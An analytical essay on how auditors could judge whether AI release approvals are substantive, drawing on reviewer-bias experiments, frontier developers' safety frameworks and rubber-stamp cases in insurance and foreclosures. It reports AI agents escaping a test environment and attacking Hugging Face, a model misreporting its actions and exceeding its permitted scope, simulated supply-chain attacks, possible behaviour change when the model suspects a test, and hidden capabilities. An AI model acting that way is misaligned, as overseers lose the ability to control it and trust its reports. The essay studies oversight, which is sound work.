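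Adding a different kind of reviewer may help more than adding another of the same kind. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review of 22 randomised trials, found little evidence that training or checklists improve reviews. Two trials that added a reviewer with statistical expertise had favourable results, though both took place at a single journal. That fits the audit experiments, in which a mixed pair did best.

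### Whether the journal trials are too harsh

Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care and a referee in an early *BMJ* experiment of this kind, disputed what it showed in a letter to Times Higher Education. She had told the editors that the paper she was sent contained fatal flaws, listed three of them, and offered to look more closely if they wanted fuller comments. They never asked. She suspected that many referees did the same, stopping once they had found enough errors to reject the paper.

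Her objection is a good one, and the later trial's results partly support it. The reviewers were much better at deciding whether to reject a paper than at finding its errors. The papers were bad enough to deserve rejection, and even among the untrained reviewers 76% rejected the second paper, although they had found only a quarter of its major errors.

A release panel is in a similar position if it only has to decide whether to stop a release, since one serious problem is enough. But a developer that delays a release will usually fix the problem and come back. If the panel stopped looking after finding that problem, the second version may still contain others, and the panel will be inclined to approve it because its main objection has been resolved. The panel should therefore review the second version from the beginning.

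Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they found a fatal flaw, but that doesn't explain all the missed errors. Reviewers who did not reject the papers had no such reason to stop, and they found fewer errors than those who did. There is also some evidence from real defects. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which referees identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

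*The present and future of peer review* notes that people may also behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Godlee and colleagues had allowed for this by including a group of reviewers who didn't know about the study, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many weaknesses they found.

### Experts reviewing work that a model produced

A release panel may read a summary that a model wrote, or results from test software that a model coded. A model can produce fluent, tidy work even when the work is wrong, so a reviewer loses some of the signs, such as a muddled paragraph, that point to carelessness in a human preparer.

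In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. The model sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with it caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and made fewer false claims. OpenAI was testing its own tool, and code is easier to check than an argument about biological risk, but the flawless ratings are a reason for caution about human approval of a model's work.

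A machine's wrong conclusion can also mislead experts. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, showed 27 radiologists 50 breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

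The effect resembles the one Wilks found with partners, and the remedy is similar. Panel members should form a view from the results before reading a model's summary of them.

### Applying the experiments to a release panel

The detection rates in these studies can't be used to estimate how often a release panel misses errors, because most of the auditors were staff, seniors and managers, while a panel consists of heads of departments. If the pattern by rank continues at higher levels, panel members will be better than these auditors at noticing that a test doesn't address the risk, but worse at noticing that a score doesn't match the log. A simple way for a developer to address that weakness could be to have a junior analyst from outside the evaluation team trace the figures before the panel meets.

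The tasks also differ. An auditor in an experiment reviews a hypothetical file and can't call the person who prepared it. The *BMJ* referees were unpaid and knew that the papers were part of a study. The invented panel has seven days and can question the evaluation team or ask for a test to be repeated, so it might do considerably better. But it also faces the pressure of a launch date, which the experiments mostly left out.

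Researchers can count missed errors only if they know what the errors are. The detection rates therefore apply, at best, to the parts of an evidence pack that have a right answer, such as whether a chart shows the correct version of the model. They don't measure how often experts would wrongly conclude that a model is below the CB-2 threshold, because nobody has the correct answers to check those conclusions against.

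The experiments on bias don't have this limitation. Wilks gave two groups the same evidence and the same partner's opinion, but in a different order, and the groups read the evidence differently. The order has no bearing on whether the company will survive, so at least one group misread the evidence, whatever the truth about the company. Tan and Jamal could draw a similar conclusion from identical memos with and without names. These effects may differ in size in a release panel, but there is no obvious reason senior scientists would be immune to them.

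The kind of accountability reviewers face may also affect how well they review. *The Effect of Process Accountability on the Evaluation of Audit Evidence* (2010), a dissertation that tested practising auditors, compared holding reviewers accountable for the outcome with holding them accountable for how they reached it. Accountability for the process improved their performance. A release panel would have to rely on process accountability anyway, because the outcomes of its approvals are so hard to observe.

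A developer could test its reviewers for the effect that Wilks found, even without knowing the right answers. It could give qualified staff an old evidence pack, show half of them the chief scientist's opinion before they read the pack and the other half afterwards, and compare how the two groups rate each result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, it would need about 26 people in each group. A large developer could find that many, but a small one would have to share the exercise with others, using a pack it didn't mind them seeing.

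## What is publicly known about release approvals at frontier AI developers?

Only a developer, or an outsider it lets in, can check a reviewer's list against the evaluation log or sit in on a panel's meeting. Everyone else must rely on what developers publish, mainly their safety frameworks. METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023 and counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When METR compared three policies, it found that all the developers intended to explore ways to be held accountable, such as oversight by third parties or boards.

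An auditor could use a framework to judge the design of an approval, but not its operation. OpenAI is a useful first example because it published several accounts of its process during 2026.

### OpenAI's advisers, leaders and board

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

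In the invented panel, any member can stop a release, and only the board can overrule that member. OpenAI leaves the decision to people who are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. This arrangement is common in business and makes it clear who is responsible, but even good advice offers no protection if leadership ignores it. An auditor would ask for every recommendation since the last audit, identify those that leadership rejected or weakened, and check whether the committee heard about each one before the release.

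OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the framework's two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, so OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could introduce new ways of causing it, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. The thresholds apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. OpenAI put deliberate underperformance in tests into a separate research category, for which it was still developing evaluations. The advisory group could therefore follow the framework and still clear a model that had hidden its capabilities.

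In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to its legal duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. Under the new document, the company first runs tests that approximate the risk, having decided beforehand which scores suggest that a model may have reached a new tier. It then weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, before making a final judgement. A high score therefore starts an investigation but doesn't settle whether the model has reached the tier, which is how criteria for investigation should work. OpenAI also writes that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

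If the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why, along with foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. This is probably the most useful commitment in the document for an auditor. Suppose OpenAI approves a model in March because its filters block nearly all harmful cyber requests, and lists a public method of defeating the filters as a condition that would invalidate the justification. If someone publishes such a method in May, the auditor can check whether anyone reconsidered the approval. If the list contains only phrases like "new information about risk", the auditor has found a weakness in the design. But OpenAI does not commit to publishing the full justification, so an outsider can't make this check.

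Some of the other commitments are hard to test because OpenAI qualified them. It "may" ask outside experts for input, and it "may" run lighter evaluations when it suspects that a model's risk has changed. The written justification reflects advice from the Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate", so an auditor could not find a violation even if no outside expert looked at any of six releases. OpenAI commits more firmly to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is above the acceptable level, publishing material changes to the framework within 30 days, and assessing the framework at least once a year.

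Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its safety report on its most capable models. This is one of the firmer commitments, but OpenAI does not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. Releases can be delayed, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) mentions holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because the company needed more time to meet its safety standards. If OpenAI skips an update because a successor is due in three weeks, and the successor takes six months, the old model stays in use with an out-of-date report. An auditor should check what happened after each update skipped for this reason.

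The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, and the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board also sees material changes to the framework. If a model launches everywhere on the same day, an auditor would want to know whether the Irish directors saw the evidence before the launch.

### Changes after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A review held just before public release would not have prevented this, because the agents escaped during testing.

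*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The control was therefore circular, because OpenAI used an estimate of the model's abilities to decide how closely to monitor it, but needed to monitor it to find out that the estimate was wrong. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on its most capable models, which adds about 20% to the computing cost.

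OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. Meanwhile, it was still using the framework to classify a new model, Astra. An auditor would have to establish which version applied on the day of each decision.

The classification of Astra is some of the best public evidence that OpenAI's process can affect what the company does. OpenAI first announced that the model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and paused work on it. After gathering more evidence, it published *Path to Astra* on 1 September, designating Astra as its first model at that level. The designation requires stronger safeguards, and a company has little reason to take on that burden unless it believes the conclusion is true. But outsiders can't tell how much the Safety Advisory Group influenced the decision. The group may have pressed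 for the designation, or it may have endorsed what leadership had already decided. A dated copy of its recommendation would help to show which.

Later that month, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, several senior managers should review the case, including a research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should have a veto.

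Giving every manager a veto makes it much harder for a flaw to get through, but it also stops more safe runs. Suppose each of three managers notices a serious flaw 60% of the time and wrongly objects to 10% of safe runs. If one of them decides alone, the flaw gets through 40% of the time. If any of them can stop the run, and they judge independently, it gets through about 6% of the time, but they block about 27% of safe runs.

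The real gain would be smaller because the managers' judgements wouldn't be fully independent. The research lead's veto is the least independent, since OpenAI wants the people in charge of a run to be accountable for its safety case. IT之家 reports that this should count in their performance reviews. That gives the research lead reason both to write a good safety case and to avoid rejecting it.

Two other proposals would make an auditor's work easier. OpenAI recommends keeping records of what agents do in storage that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so an auditor would have less reason to worry that someone had deleted a run. OpenAI also wants a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. The pause should leave a trace in the system without anyone filling in a form. The guidelines cover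 only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to the decision to release a model.

On 18 November, OpenAI described a three-stage process: research in sealed-off environments, use by its own employees, and release to other people. A model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage, so the reviews cover use inside the company, which the invented panel's timing does not. But OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so a review that never reached either body would still comply.

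### Who prepares OpenAI's evidence

The Financial Times reported in August that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), an article on the technology news site The Next Web, repeated this and added OpenAI's reply the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said. According to the company, research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

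The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report, and The Next Web acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The Next Web treats one part as undisputed: senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and cyber.

An auditor would care more about whether someone combines the team's work than whether the team still exists. Three modest concerns about separate subjects could together be a good reason to delay a release. If the company's account is right, Jain is presumably the person who sees all three. The auditor would ask what she receives, how much time she has to study it, and whether she changes anything before it goes to the Safety Advisory Group.

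### Approvals at the other developers

Other developers also give some information about who decides, in varying detail. The table shows the arrangements in one dated version of each framework.

| Developer and version | Who prepares the case | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Staff write one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
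| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Staff write a safety case | A corporate governance body |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff write up the evaluations and make a recommendation | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Meta, February 2025 | Internal and outside researchers contribute | Senior decision-makers |

Anthropic's approval process is the easiest to audit because it specifies which two officers make the decision, so an auditor knows whose notes to ask for. Before going ahead, the two officers also had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors.

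In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3, which relies on published risk reports. Outsiders can look for the weakest of the eight numbered claims in the August report, and METR has reviewed part of an earlier report. This is more than most companies disclose about any internal decision. However, a finished argument usually shows little about the objections people raised while writing it, which an auditor would also want to see.

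Google DeepMind requires a safety case when a model reaches one of its critical capability levels. In September 2025 it extended this requirement to some large-scale uses inside the company. If evaluators wrongly conclude that a model hasn't reached the level, nobody writes a safety case for the governance body to review. An auditor should therefore test some of the models judged not to need a safety case, as well as those that did.

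An auditor would also need to check who the "delegates" in Microsoft's framework are, because an executive may hand the decision to an experienced deputy or to someone too junior to say no to a product team. Meta's "senior decision-makers" could be almost anyone with a senior title, so the auditor would need their names to assess their competence.

xAI took a different approach in August 2025. It wrote that it intended to appoint an owner for each major risk, and it set numerical limits, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted queries. An auditor could repeat that test and get a clear answer, which she can't do with most frameworks. She would still need to know who could approve a model that answered one in 18.

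### A trial that skipped the safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before release. In June 2024, Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. His source, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, believed the test used an unreleased version of GPT-4. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used an OpenAI model. It later confirmed that small trials had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the trials beforehand.

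An auditor who chose releases to test from the board's minutes would never have found this one, even if she had confirmed that the board carefully reviewed every model it saw. She has to start from another source, as she would to find customer contracts missing from a company's report. She could use server records to list the models that answered users' requests, then look for an approval dated before each model's first request.

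The case also shows why a developer has to define what counts as a release. The staff who ran the trial may have thought of it as a small experiment, because only some users in one country saw the results. A rule that covered any public use, however small, would have left less room for that interpretation. The framework OpenAI published in May 2026 applies to models it has deployed externally and "in some cases internally", so its auditor would need a list of those internal cases.

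### What scores for written frameworks can show

Stelling and colleagues also scored the 12 companies' frameworks on internal audit and found it almost absent. Microsoft scored 50%, Anthropic 25%, and Google DeepMind and xAI 10% each. Microsoft's framework is subject to the company's independent internal audit, which probably explains its higher score.

The scores cover only what companies wrote, so a developer would score well for mentioning an audit team with nothing to do and badly for leaving out a good one. Microsoft's high score doesn't contradict the trial in India, which took place more than two years before the framework came out. But an auditor couldn't use the score as evidence that such a trial would now go to the board.

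The absence of audits of release approvals is odd because developers already pay for audits of other controls. OpenAI's security controls go through SOC 2 Type II audits, in which outside accountants test whether controls were suitably designed and worked over a period of time. OpenAI provides for no equivalent audit of its release approvals and relies instead on its own legal and compliance reviews and its own yearly assessment of the framework. For the EU code, it promises to write a plan to fix any failure to follow the framework, but this covers only the failures it identifies.

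### Legal duties and voluntary pledges

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and to release a transparency report with each new frontier model. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their framework, so a developer that describes a review but doesn't perform it takes a legal risk. Legislators removed an outside audit requirement from the bill before passing it, so an official who suspects that a developer skipped a review may have no independent report to consult.

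Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI send their frameworks and model reports to the EU's AI Office, but can publish shorter versions. OpenAI describes its May 2026 document as the public summary of its EU framework. The full framework may contain details, such as the names of approvers, that would answer some of an auditor's questions.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further, calling for audits from 2028. Companies have also asked for more regulation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state legislation until Congress acts.

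Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes the accord as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The assessors OpenAI named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* will look mainly at its models, safeguards and monitoring, so their work may not cover how the company approves a release.

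The value of these audits depends on what the auditor has to test. If she only has to confirm that a developer has a framework and that its panel meets, she will repeat the kind of work that PCAOB inspectors criticised in 2010. A useful law would require her to pick some releases and find out how the reviewers dealt with the worst results.

### Much about design, little about operation

An auditor with only the public documents could assess part of the design of OpenAI's and Anthropic's release approvals, because the documents show roughly who recommends, who decides, and some of the rules they follow. The documents show less about Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and very little about Meta. The auditor could not give an opinion on the operating effectiveness of approvals at any of the six companies.

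Developers mostly publish their own descriptions of how they approve releases. An auditor would class these as inquiry, the weakest kind of evidence. System cards and risk reports are stronger evidence because they contain results and arguments that readers can examine, but the company chooses what to include. METR's reviews add an independent opinion on some of the conclusions, but not on the approvers' work.

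The public learns most about how release approvals work in practice when something goes wrong. The attack on Hugging Face revealed that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, and a former employee revealed the trial in India. Such cases are a poor basis for estimating how often approvals fail, because outsiders hear about a failure when a victim notices or someone speaks up, but may never learn that a panel sent a model back for more work.

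A lawsuit against OpenAI may reveal more. In November 2026, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. The complaint also alleged that in the weeks before the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the hack one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

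These are allegations, and they concern testing more than release. But if the case continues, the state can demand internal messages, logs and minutes, which an auditor would need to compare what OpenAI wrote about its oversight with what its staff did.

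## Which signs separate a substantive approval from a rubber stamp?

A rubber stamp is an approval the reviewer would have given regardless of the evidence. Its paperwork can look the same as that from a careful review. Health insurers, mortgage companies and medical laboratories have all had this problem on a much larger scale than AI developers, and their cases suggest what an auditor could look for.

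### Denials, affidavits and slides

In many US states, a doctor employed by a health insurer must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An algorithm flagged tests that didn't match Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50.

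At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have left her less than ten seconds for each even if she had done nothing else during working hours.

Patients could not have worked this out from their denial letters, which had a medical director's signature and called the test not medically necessary. The evidence came from a monthly Cigna spreadsheet showing how fast each doctor cleared these cases. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, but did not answer detailed questions about the numbers.

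Appeals could have tested the denials, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden appealed after Cigna refused to cover his $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer then overturned it. A later ProPublica article quotes a congressional letter to Cigna, which cites figures showing that about 80% of appeals against another kind of denial succeeded. People who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so the 80% can't be used as an error rate for the 300,000 denials.

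Mortgage companies had a similar problem with sworn statements. In many states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home, and an employee swears in an affidavit that she personally knows facts such as how much the borrower owes. By 2010, homeowners' lawyers had questioned some of these employees under oath, and one of them, Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which allows about a minute for each. The Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes* describes how the testimony led people to doubt that signers knew the facts, and how several large companies halted foreclosure sales to check their procedures.

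Bank of America was one of the companies that paused. HUD OIG (2012), the inspector general of the US housing department, reported that the bank finished its review within weeks. The bank announced that it had found no problems but would resubmit 102,000 affidavits. It would have had little reason to replace them if it was sure they were sound. The inspector general also reported that the bank limited the auditors' access to employees and information.

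Federal examiners then interviewed staff and read about 2,800 foreclosure files, according to the US deposit insurer (FDIC, 2011). They found that people often signed documents without personally checking them. The regulators summarised their findings in the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, 2011). In April 2011, 14 mortgage companies accepted enforcement orders. The regulator of national banks (OCC, 2011) acted against eight of them, including Bank of America, Citibank, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo. In July the Federal Reserve told the House Financial Services Committee that the companies' own internal audits had failed to identify specific weaknesses.

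Medical laboratories have a rule meant to prevent this kind of failure. A cytotechnologist examines cells, such as those from a cervical smear, under a microscope to decide whether they look abnormal. Most slides are normal, so someone who hurries will usually be right, and may not learn for years that she missed a cancer. In 1987 The Wall Street Journal reported that overworked technicians, some paid by the slide, were missing cancers, and Congress passed a law the next year.

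Under the resulting rule, quoted in a comment by ASCT (2012), a professional society for cytotechnologists, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Those 100 slides must be spread over at least eight hours, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The laboratory must also set a limit for each person based on performance, reassess it at least every six months, and not use 100 as a performance target. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), cytotechnologists must record the hours they spend examining slides. In New York, proposed standards from the Wadsworth Center (2026), the state's public health laboratory, include a limit of 80 gynecologic slides, or six minutes each.

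The limits are higher for people who use imaging devices. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* gives 200 slides a day for one device and 170 for another. A reviewer may reasonably need less time when a machine does part of the work, but each device has its own limit, and laboratories can't assume a saving.

The cytology rule lets an inspector find fault with a laboratory before anyone misses a cancer. The insurance and foreclosure cases were discovered mainly because a few people had signed so many documents. A release panel that makes six decisions a year will never reach such numbers, so an auditor needs signs she can look for in a single approval.

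### Signs in the records of a release panel

The auditor can start with reading time. If the invented panel's 60-page evidence pack has 400 words a page, reading it at 250 words a minute takes 96 minutes, without stopping to check any figures. If the document system's access log shows that a member had the pack open for only 20 minutes, and he didn't print or download it, he can't have read it all. But a member who had it open for three hours may not have been reading it the whole time. Reading time can therefore show that a full review was impossible, but not that a review was good. The auditor should also count everything else the member had to approve that week.

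Automation makes reading time harder to interpret. In April 2025 The Decoder noted reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it strike "a good balance". He may be right, since software can run tests much faster than people can. But faster tests don't help the panel read faster, so an auditor should measure testing time and reading time separately.

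The message threads between the panel and the evaluation team show whether members asked specific questions. One test is to remove the model's name and see whether the question could be about any release, as "Are we comfortable with the cyber risk?" could. An example of a specific question is "Why did the model solve only one website attack when the last one solved two?", which could only be about the June release.

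Changes and conditions are better evidence because they show that the review had an effect. Suppose the panel approves a model in March on three conditions:

- The product team adds identity checks for users who want the advanced cyber features.
- The evaluation team repeats the industrial control tests.
- The company continues to monitor misuse.

The third condition requires something the company was already doing, and nobody could complete it. The auditor should count only conditions that somebody could fail to meet. For these, she needs the panel's decision, the list of open tasks and the evidence used to close each one. She then compares the closing dates with the date of the first user request in the server logs. If the identity checks went live two weeks after the model did, the panel's condition did not protect anyone during that time.

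Substantive review should also produce some recorded dissent. Five members voting on six releases cast 30 votes a year. If each vote independently had a 10% chance of raising a serious reservation, the chance of no reservations all year would be about 4%. Members influence each other and share the same evidence, so the real figure would be higher, but an auditor should still look into a year without a single written doubt. OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases list dissents in the form of "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain why. Mowshowitz would also like board members and ordinary technical staff to be able to veto training, use and release, so that the power to object isn't limited to one level of management.

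To see whether reviewers gain from a launch, the auditor needs their bonus terms and performance goals. Cigna's monthly scorecard tracked how quickly doctors cleared cases, which gave them no reason to slow down. At an AI developer, taking launch dates out of a reviewer's bonus helps, but most senior staff own shares, which may gain value after a successful launch. Only outsiders could be free of that interest, and even they may hope that the developer will hire them again.

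The auditor can also check whether the company fixed the launch date before the safety evidence was complete. Conference bookings, advertising contracts and messages to large customers will usually show the date. If the company told customers on 1 May that the model would launch on 10 June, and the last safety results arrived on 8 June, the panel had two days to review them and a strong reason to approve. This is only a warning sign, because companies have to plan and dates can move. According to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra several weeks late because it was rebuilding its safety tools after the Hugging Face attack. An auditor would count that delay in OpenAI's favour.

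### Why a clean approval record says little

A panel's approval rate is the easiest figure to get, but it is a poor way to spot a rubber stamp. Suppose a serious panel refuses 5% of releases and a rubber stamp never refuses any. Starting from even odds, the probability that the panel is a rubber stamp after *n* straight approvals is

1 / (1 + 0.95^*n*).

After six approvals, the probability is only 58%. After 20, which would take the invented developer more than three years, it is 74%. Reaching 95% takes 58 straight approvals, or nearly ten years.

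The 5% is an assumption, and the result depends on it. If a serious panel would refuse one release in five, six approvals would raise the probability to 79%. But an excellent panel may almost never refuse a release, because a good developer's teams hold back doubtful models before the panel sees them.

An auditor can learn more from the conditions a panel sets than from its refusals, because conditions are more common. Suppose a serious panel sets a genuine condition on 60% of releases and a rubber-stamp panel on 10%, and that the two kinds of panel are equally likely at the outset. If six approvals in a row had no conditions, the probability that the panel was a rubber stamp would be about 99%. If three of the six had conditions, it would be about 5%. I invented these rates, and nobody has measured the real ones, but a serious panel will probably ask for changes much more often than it refuses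 a release.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Refusals are much rarer than approvals and more informative. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after it released GPT-6 Astra. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, based partly on an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

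OpenAI seems to have given something up by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* that the model was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. The decision came just before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company has launched products in the past. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), Jain said that there is always a trade-off with safety and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A company that approved every model would probably have released this one, perhaps with a note about its limitations.

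A refusal is weaker evidence against a rubber stamp if a careless company would also have refused. If a serious panel refuses 5% of releases and a rubber stamp refuses only 0.5%, one refusal raises the probability that the panel is serious from 50% to 91%. But if the model was so unreliable that any company would have held it back for commercial reasons, the refusal is almost no evidence of serious safety review. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave some support to the commercial explanation when he described the decision on CNBC as part of the normal course of business. Mowshowitz summarises Altman's point as being that the model would not have been good for users.

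Three other facts make the refusal less impressive:

- OpenAI already had a new flagship model on sale, so it lost less than it would have with an old one.
- It will reuse the base model for later versions of GPT-6.
- It was under heavy public criticism after its agents had attacked outside websites, so another incident could have cost it more than a delay.

These points mean the case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if refusing a model left it well behind a competitor, though the safety concerns may still have been genuine.

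It is also unclear from the decision whether OpenAI applied the same standard to GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. In simulations, the model carried out a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It sometimes reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope and did it anyway. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation, so releasing it with safeguards could have been reasonable. But going beyond its scope is one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders could judge whether OpenAI was consistent only if it published its standard and both models'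 scores against it.

As with the Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra, outsiders can't tell what part OpenAI's advisory group played, because the public accounts don't mention a recommendation. If managers dropped the model before the group saw it, the refusal isn't evidence about the group.

Critics disagreed about the decision. Mowshowitz, who often criticises AI developers, credited OpenAI for the decision and its openness, found the reasons compelling, and thought that releases had become too frequent. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, was not reassured and asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. In November California's attorney general described an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth and rapid model development over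 safety", according to ITPro. The refusal is some evidence against that description, but one decision can't outweigh the 80 incidents that California alleges, most of which were not about releases.

OpenAI's next release from the same base model will be a better test. In November OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time, which sounds as if it has delayed the release rather than ruled it out. Jain told the Journal that the company would look for the cause and train the model with rewards for the right behaviour. If OpenAI then repeats the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, a better score might mean only that the model has learned to pass those tests. An auditor should ask for new tests of honesty and scope, and check that the passing standard is no lower than it was in September.

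### Twice as much code and nearly the same merge rate

Approval rates and later failures can both stay steady while the review behind them changes a great deal. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked staff to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, monthly pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before merging) rose from 21.2 to 44.3 per active developer.

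The merge rate, roughly an approval rate, fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes also fell slightly. Anyone who saw only these two figures would conclude that review was working as well as before.

But the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, while automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The company's total number of pull requests also grew 3.1 times, so these shares don't show how the number in each category changed. The table starts from 100 pull requests in early 2025 and assumes that the shares and the volume refer to the same months.

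| Kind of human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number that nobody reviewed rose about ninefold. Whether this is a problem depends on why later failures didn't increase. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human reviewers may never have prevented many of these failures. The damage may also take longer to appear, since the researchers tracked undone changes and quick fixes but not security holes or code that is hard to maintain. He and colleagues regard their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but don't rule out harm that appears more slowly.

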